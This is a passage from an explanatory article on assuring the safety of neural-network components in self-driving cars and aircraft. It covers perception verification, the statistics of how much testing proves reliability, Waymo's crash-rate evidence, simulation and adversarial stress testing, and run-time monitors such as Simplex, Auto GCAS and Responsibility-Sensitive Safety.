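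*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaced the two unexplained numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, which makes it possible to state the range of conditions a guarantee covers. Its image generator also matched new simulator images more closely than earlier generators did.

They tested their verification method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided its starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. Using an older generator of grey images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided. Most of the collisions are weak evidence of a fault in the network, since by a rough calculation the car could not have stopped in about 32% of the starting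 conditions even with full braking from the start.

The analysis took 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time. With colour images and the new generator, 550 hours were enough to settle about 82% of the cells. The more accurate perception network was also harder to verify. In about 10 hours, the team could verify 120 cells with a simple network but only 10 with a larger one that measured distance more than twice as accurately. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator's images match a real camera's.

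Another approach models the network's mistakes instead of the images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran a larger version of TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it mistook one range of positions or angles for another. For example, when the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead, the network reported a leftward angle 30% of the time. They put these frequencies into a model of the aircraft's movement and calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

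That probability is useful to a regulator who works with failure rates, but it holds only if the images are typical of those in service and conditions don't change. The model also draws each mistake independently, so three leftward mistakes in a row would have a probability of about 3%. If a shadow caused the first mistake, however, the next two would be likely to follow, and the true probability could be close to 30%.

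*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines measured errors with reachability analysis. It uses labelled images to find an error limit for each region of the state space, since a network may be accurate near the centre line and poor near the edge. The reachability analysis then allows for any error within these limits. A later version, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), tightens the limits and handles systems with more variables.

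The limits hold only with a stated probability, and to be useful, that probability has to apply to a whole journey rather than to a single image. At 20 images a second, a 16-second taxi produces 320 images. If each had an independent 99% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that all of them did would be about 4%.

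## How much testing would be enough, and can simulation supply it?

The proofs described so far cover small networks and environments that engineers can describe with equations. The National Academies conclude that verification of large perception networks has to rely on testing. The simplest test is to run the whole system and count its failures, but this becomes impractical when failures must be very rare.

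### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

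The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same rule gives the 0.03% mentioned earlier for 10,000 test images without an error. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

For a failure rate of one per billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years.

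Cars have an easier target, because people usually compare them with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

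Two papers from 1993 had already made the same case for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it improved as programmers removed bugs. For one program, one model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

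Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how well a failure-free run predicts future reliability. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The odds are even when t equals t₀, so even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first.

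Repairing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long test run would give much confidence that it had not.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products and mathematical proofs about the design. They concluded that combining this evidence with test results raises the reliability that developers can demonstrate, but not by enough to reach such extreme targets. Developers can ease the problem by designing a system so that they need to demonstrate less reliability for each part.

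### What prior evidence is worth

Bayesian statistics combines test results with a *prior*, which is what an assessor believed before the test. But the assessor may have to invent much of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires only a few beliefs that evidence can support. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

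In the main example, an assessor is 90% confident before any road test that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but needs to show only that it is as safe as they are. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability is that the car is barely less safe than human drivers, since that is the unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record.

The starting odds in favour of the safe car are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death multiplies them by about e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸), so the test needs ln(2.1)/(1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or roughly 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts only 10% confident must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

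The saving depends on whether the assessor's 90% confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini provide a way to check. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor has no other information, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But a use counts as a success only if the product met the extreme target, and someone must have established that for all eight. Conventional software that has flown in thousands of aircraft for decades might come close. Learned components have no such history, so a 90% prior would have to rest on something else. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary means.

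With the same 90% prior, one death raises the distance needed to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles to 3.9 billion miles. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is lower than the assessor's original target, because the prior does not distinguish a car that just meets the target from one that beats it.

Miles may not be independent either, since a fleet can drive the same easy street repeatedly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses the case where an assessor doubts independence. Consecutive failures then require more further testing than the same number of scattered ones. Surprisingly, seeing some failures can allow confidence to approach certainty eventually, presumably because a record without failures might mean only that the miles were all similar.

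### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The total is about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Waymo compares its crash rate with a human benchmark based on police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a collision with a Waymo car usually involves only one from Waymo's fleet. It includes crashes regardless of fault. The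 basic method has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles.

The table shows the counts implied by Waymo's published reductions. The 95% intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts, the standard method for rare events. They don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

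| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

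Chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large. Smaller differences take much more driving to establish. According to Zhao and colleagues, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show merely that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are safer than human drivers.

At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, though that rate is a rough guide because it includes motorways and every kind of vehicle. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. The zero-failure rule applies only if there have been no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

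Results for single cities are also weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes there over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even if there had been no serious crashes in that time, those hours would support a rate of about 3 in 10 million per hour, almost 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system.

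Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because national research suggests that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, so any underreporting there makes Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits Waymo's results for serious crashes, but for injuries of any kind the ratio is less than six.

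Waymo produced most of this evidence about itself. Quartz (2026) reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluation and pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent evaluation in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, and Axios reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study covered about 50 million miles, and the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

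Companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the IIHS researchers read the reports and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only 22% of 736 reports involving automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction relative to human drivers would have been 37% instead of 68%. Results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

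The study supports Waymo's main claim, especially for injuries, where the result depends less on which minor collisions are counted. It is only partly independent, since the mileage came from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, and IIHS notes that no national rule requires them to, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

### When the software changes

Waymo's total combines miles from every software release since the service began. The company says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. The combined total is a reasonable basis for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the safety of the next release.

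Injury statistics can miss a dangerous fault, as the school-bus recall shows. A software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions, and some then drove past stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, although it put children at risk.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version still counts after an update. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the safety claim. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the old version's mileage because the old version was assessed with a 90% prior, and the assessor now has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

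Beyond a certain point, more miles in the old version make the new version *harder* to accept. After a very long clean record, the two likely explanations are that both versions are safe, or that the old one was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse. Further miles in the old version favour the second explanation.

A change of surroundings raises the same difficulty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drove safely in winter and now has to be shown to be safe in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because 9% of summer driving situations are hazardous, against 14% in winter. But 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

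One practical response is to expand deployment slowly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run without failure has only a 50% chance of doubling that record, but a 91% chance of extending it by a tenth. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related proposal, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys in stages and uses the safe miles from each stage to justify the next. This limits the harm from a bad release, though the public still bears the risk at every stage.

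### Making rare events common

Developers can also collect miles in simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, compared with 20 million on roads.

Running a test faster than real time helps some systems far more than others. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, showing ultra-high reliability takes about 16 days. Testing a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would take over a million years at the same speed. Cars and aircraft are much closer to the second case, so developers need to skip uneventful operation as well as speed it up.

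*Importance sampling* does this by making dangerous situations common in the simulator and then correcting for the exaggeration. Let r(x) be how often situation x occurs on real roads, s(x) how often the simulator produces it, and f(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. Then

crash rate = Σ r(x) f(x) = Σ s(x) × [r(x)/s(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over simulated drives in which each crash counts as r(x)/s(x) of a crash.

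Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one drive in 1,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 10,000 drives. If the simulator includes a sharp cut-in on half of all drives, 1,000 drives will contain about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The weighted total is 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 drives gives one in 10,000, the true rate.

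Measuring the crash rate to within 20% still takes about 96 crashes, but about 1,900 altered drives would produce that many, compared with 960,000 ordinary drives.

The method can also mislead. Suppose that on one drive in 10,000 a load falls from a lorry and the car always hits it, which raises the true crash rate from one to two in 10,000. If engineers focus on cut-ins and let the simulator drop a load only once in 100,000 drives, a run of 1,000 drives has about a 99% chance of containing no such crash. The estimate will usually be close to one in 10,000, half the true rate. About one run in 100 will include a fallen load, which has a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate up to around 100 in 10,000. The average over many runs is right, but almost every single run is wrong, and most make the car look safer than it is.

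Engineers therefore have to know roughly where the failures are before they can sample them well. They can find out with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, adjusts the simulator to favour the conditions that came closest to failure, and repeats the process. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have applied such methods to complete self-driving systems.

### Training an adversary

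In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced *adaptive stress testing* for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning program controls the simulator's random choices, such as how the other pilot flies, and receives a reward for causing a collision. Each choice also adds the logarithm of its probability to the program's score, which penalizes unlikely choices. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the highest-scoring sequence of choices is the most likely way for the system to fail.

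For example, one route to a collision might need three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1, for a combined probability of 0.001. Another might need one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 and two ordinary events with probabilities of 0.9, for a combined probability of about 0.008. The adversary should choose the second route, even though it contains the least likely single event. Without the penalty, it might make a pedestrian jump in front of the car, which would reveal nothing about the controller.

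Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. An adversary using deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than one using tree search, and needed fewer simulations. Engineers can study and fix such failures. But finding the most likely route to failure does not give the failure rate, because many less likely routes may together cause more failures.

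A 2023 study in *Nature* by Shuo Feng and colleagues combined a trained adversary with importance sampling to estimate the crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the few moments that matter have little influence on training. The team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which they called dense reinforcement learning. The surrounding vehicles learned when to make a dangerous move, and the team weighted the results to correct for such moves being more frequent than in ordinary driving. They tested a real automated car on test tracks with computer-generated traffic around it. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing through ordinary driving.

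A speed-up of 100,000 would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 2,750, but the corrected rate describes the traffic model that the researchers built from recorded driving, which may differ from real traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half the true one. Further simulation will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

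The main obstacle in 2026 is therefore the model of the world, more than the speed of the search. Salako and Muhammad point out that such methods typically need validated simulation models, detailed failure data or complete priors. They also cite calls for firmer statistical rules on when to stop testing, how much risk remains and what a developer may claim about a simulator's realism.

Salako and Muhammad show how easily the data can fall short in their study of a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or brakes. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. The researchers found that if a log records four failures in 50,000 decisions but not which kind they were, even an assessor who assumes the worst can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Collecting better data may require a simulator to reconstruct what would have happened without braking,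 because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary.

### How far to trust the simulator

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with reality one part at a time. They can brake a real car on a track from several speeds and compare the stopping distances with simulated ones. They can run the perception network on real and simulated images of the same scene and check that it makes similar mistakes on both. For traffic, they can compare how often simulated and real drivers cut in and how much room they leave. They can start the simulator from the first seconds of a recorded drive and see whether it continues similarly. As when testing a neural network, they should make the final comparison on recordings that nobody used to build the simulator. A United Nations rule on automated driving also covers the credibility of such tests.

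A simulator's close match to ordinary driving is weak evidence that it predicts failures accurately, because a small mismatch has a much larger effect on the rate of rare events. Suppose a simulated car stops with an average of 10 metres to spare, and the distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A collision is then five standard deviations from the average and happens in about 3 stops in 10 million. If the real brakes need one more metre, the rate is 12 times higher. If instead the average is right but the real standard deviation is 2.5 metres, the rate is about 110 times higher. Engineers who measured twenty stops on a track would know the standard deviation only to within about 0.3 metres, so they could easily miss the difference.

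The National Academies call the mismatch between simulated training data and real use "sim-to-real shift". It affects evaluation as well as training, since a network may do better on clean simulated images than on real ones. Other road users are also hard to simulate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how the other simulated road users respond when one car behaves differently.

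Even with better physics, simulation is also limited by what the simulator omits. If a developer simulates 3 billion hours without a failure, that supports a rate below one failure per billion hours *in the simulator*. If the simulator omits something that causes a real failure once every million hours, the true rate is at least 1,000 times higher. Ruling out such omissions at the one-in-a-billion level by road testing alone would take 3 billion hours of real driving.

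Simulation still reduces the burden considerably, because engineers can test brakes, tyres and cameras separately, thousands of times each. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that it may be feasible to test a complete system sufficiently where high confidence in a realistic simulation is justified. This is more plausible for a warehouse robot than for a car in a city, where there is no obvious limit to what might happen.

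For the same reason, a failure search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The zero-failure rule applies to random samples from the conditions of use, and an adversary's attempts are not random. The search may have run out of time, settled on one unpromising strategy, or been unable to vary the condition that causes the failure. An adversary that can move a pedestrian but cannot change how the software labels her would never have found the failure in Tempe. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran's backward search found a collision at a drone speed where millions of random encounters had produced none.

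Engineers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting known faults in the software and counting how many it finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, then finding no faults in the finished system is stronger evidence that there are none. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, which the engineers had to think of themselves.

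## What protects the system when the learned component is wrong?

A network that nobody can prove correct or test for long enough may still be usable if its worst commands never reach the brakes or rudder. In a *run-time assurance* architecture, a simpler, trusted component monitors the learned one and overrides it when needed. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the best-known version, Simplex, in 2001. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has fully verified with a simpler one that engineers can verify by standard methods.

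### Switching while recovery is still possible

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a Simplex controller as a short cycle that repeats many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates where the vehicle would be after one cycle of that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
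4. If it could, a switch passes on the learned controller's command. If not, the switch passes on the backup's command.

The switch must happen while the backup can still recover. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no backup can stop it in time. Engineers therefore work out the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. A vehicle that starts in this set stays in it, because the backup takes over whenever the learned controller's command would lead to a state outside it. This argument makes no assumption about the learned controller, so it holds whatever commands the controller gives.

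Suppose a car approaches a fixed obstacle at 20 m/s (45 mph). It can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case the network accelerates as hard as possible for one cycle before the brakes come on:

- During that cycle the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s.
- Stopping from 20.2 m/s takes 20.2² / (2 × 6) = 34.0 metres.

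The monitor must therefore brake when the gap falls below about 36 metres. If the sensors can overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres, it must brake when the measured gap falls below about 41 metres.

A simpler monitor might compare the gap only with the current stopping distance, which is 33.3 metres. If the gap were 33.4 metres, it would leave the network in control for one more cycle, and the car could then hit the obstacle at 5.6 m/s despite full braking.

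The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. If a wet road halved that rate to 3 m/s², the monitor would need 70 metres. A car that started braking at 36 metres would hit the obstacle at about 13.6 m/s (30 mph), even though the monitor had followed its rule exactly.

Engineers must also decide when the backup should return control to the network. In this example, a single cycle of braking from 36 metres slows the car enough to meet the rule again, so the network would regain control after a tenth of a second. The car could then alternate between accelerating and braking hard. A system that Hobbs and colleagues call *latched* prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

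Engineers can write the recoverable set as a formula for a car and a wall, but often not for complicated vehicles. In those cases, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and checks that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. An unverified program can even propose the backup manoeuvre, because the monitor checks each proposal. If a new one fails, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

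### Auto GCAS

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS applies the Simplex idea to a human pilot. It continually predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the ground.

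The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The system's record is the best operational evidence that a simple monitor can rescue a vehicle from an unreliable controller, but the controllers were human pilots rather than learned components. The monitor's task is also unusually clear, because the ground does not move and the map does not depend on what the pilot sees.

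The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots could switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

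### Filters that alter a command slightly

Simplex replaces the whole command, which can be abrupt. A barrier-function filter instead looks for the smallest change to the proposed command that keeps the vehicle safe. It uses the same kind of function as the barrier proofs described earlier, usually with the sign reversed so that positive values indicate safety.

For the car, let the margin *h* be the gap minus the stopping distance, *v*²/12. If the car accelerates at *u*, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/6. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. If the margin may shrink by at most its own size per second, then

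*u* ≤ 6(*h*/*v* − 1)

At 20 m/s this gives:

| Gap | Margin | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 (may coast) |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² (half braking) |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. To achieve this smoothness, the filter has to start restraining the car at 60 metres, whereas the Simplex monitor intervenes only at 36. Engineers can let the margin shrink faster, which delays the first restriction but makes the later braking harsher. When several limits apply at once, the onboard computer solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the nearest command that satisfies them all.

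*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a related filter on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test advanced autonomy. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. As that margin shrinks, the filter gives the backup more weight and the pilot less. With equal weights, a pilot command of 3 g and a backup command of 1 g would combine to 2 g.

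In September 2024 a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed the aircraft's limits on altitude and acceleration and to leave its permitted area. The team completed all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and area limits but exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because the real control system responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model of it. The model treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind. The overshoots show that the mathematical guarantee, which applied to the model, held only approximately for the jet. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

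Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, in tests that the US defence research agency DARPA began in December 2022. In September 2023, one flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A and, according to DARPA, did not need to take over during the dogfights. The flights showed that a learned controller could fly demanding manoeuvres with people ready to intervene, but they provide little evidence about whether an automatic monitor could replace those people.

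### When the obstacle is another car

When obstacles move, the recoverable set depends on what other people do. If a monitor allowed for every physically possible action, a car could never pass oncoming traffic, since any driver might swerve across the line. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). It requires a car to be safe when others behave reasonably, as defined by explicit limits on how hard they brake and accelerate.

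For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

where *v* is the following car's speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* its greatest acceleration and *b* the braking it guarantees. The car in front travels at speed *w* and brakes at no more than *B*. If the front car is stationary, the last term vanishes and the formula gives the 36 metres calculated above. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 11 metres is enough.

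RSS adds a similar rule for sideways distance, as well as rules on cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked. When a gap becomes too small, the car must respond in a set way, for example by braking at *b* or harder. RSS's designers proved that if every road user follows the rules, no collisions occur.

That proof gives little assurance about drivers who break the rules. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap must be 16 metres, and if it hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the following car needs the full 36. Choosing the limits is therefore a decision about how much risk to accept. RSS also assumes the measured positions and speeds are correct. In these examples, a 5-metre error is 14% of the gap to a fixed obstacle but almost half of the gap between two moving cars.

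### Monitors for perception

Every monitor described so far needs trustworthy measurements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) addresses this need in its run-time assurance architecture for drones, and an appendix covers a machine-learning autopilot. The standard requires the monitor, the switch and the backup to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, but the learned component need not. These trusted parts may use unassured data only after an "input manager" has checked it, for example by testing whether separately measured quantities fit a known model of how the vehicle moves.

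Under F3269, a situation counts as covered only if the monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. Developers who meet this requirement can update the learned component after certification with few changes to the approval. This is a large practical advantage because any change to a certified network would otherwise reopen the whole certification process.

A car that relies on a network to find obstacles needs another way to find them. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Sha's group, uses a conventional program that groups lidar measurements into objects. Engineers can prove that this program detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. The range at which detection is guaranteed limits the car's safe speed. For example, if that range is 36 metres for a given obstacle, the car in the earlier example must not exceed 20 m/s. The program has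 no lane information, so it may stop the car for something harmless beside the road.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the trusted program use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the car releases the throttle instead of braking to a halt. The team tested this in a simulator by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, so the network's commands ignored a parked obstacle. Each result covers ten runs.

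| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in all 10 | Finished all 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 7 |

In a separate simulator, the trusted program alerted the planning software to the missed obstacle so it could replan. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs. Both sets of results suggest that a monitor can be much less disruptive without causing collisions, at least under the experiments' assumptions that obstacles stand still, the sensors work and the lane estimates are correct.

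Bansal and colleagues also proved which network outputs the monitor may use. It may not use anything that the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both. They argue that it may use lane detection, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't take each other's output as input.

This independence is weaker than it may seem, because in the experiment a single end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same cameras and lidar, so glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong at once. Suppose that a wrong lane estimate alone causes an accident 30% of the time, an undetected obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and a wrong lane estimate misleads the monitor half of the time. By the paper's formulas, the accident probability when both functions fail is then 86% for the network alone, 30% with Perception Simplex and 58% with Synergistic Simplex.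 Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk of Synergistic Simplex in exchange for fewer needless stops, and treat double failures as outside the guarantee of either design.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

When no independent measurement exists, engineers can try to detect inputs unlike the training data and stop trusting the network when one appears. The input filter in the runway system does this. Hodge and colleagues divide such detectors into those that are part of the network and those that wrap a second model around it.

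The simplest detectors reject an input when the network's top score is low, so they miss wrong answers with high scores. In the earlier example, final numbers of 6 for "helicopter" and 1 for "bird" gave a score of 99.3%. Final numbers of 1 and −4 give the same score, because it depends only on the difference between them. An *energy* detector uses the sum of their exponentials, which is e⁶ + e¹ = 406 in the first case and e¹ + e⁻⁴ = 2.7 in the second. A low sum suggests that the image resembles neither class.

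Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples, usually by comparing the network's internal signals. Some use a second network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and raise an alarm when it rebuilds a new one badly. Engineers can also run several networks and look for disagreement, although Hodge and colleagues consider current versions inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation. For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a detector can predict the next state and compare it with the actual one, which can reveal a slippery road even when the camera image looks normal.

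Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs have high measured miss rates. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) compares detectors on small photographs, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. An energy detector missed 26% of unfamiliar images when the network had learned 10 kinds of object, and 68% when it had learned 100. DICE, a newer method, missed 21% and 52% respectively. Miss rates for driving or landing could be quite different, but these are far above 1 in 1,000.

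Readers comparing false-positive rates need to check what each one measures. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses "false-positive rate at 95%" for the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for reinforcement-learning controllers, uses a similar name for the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm.

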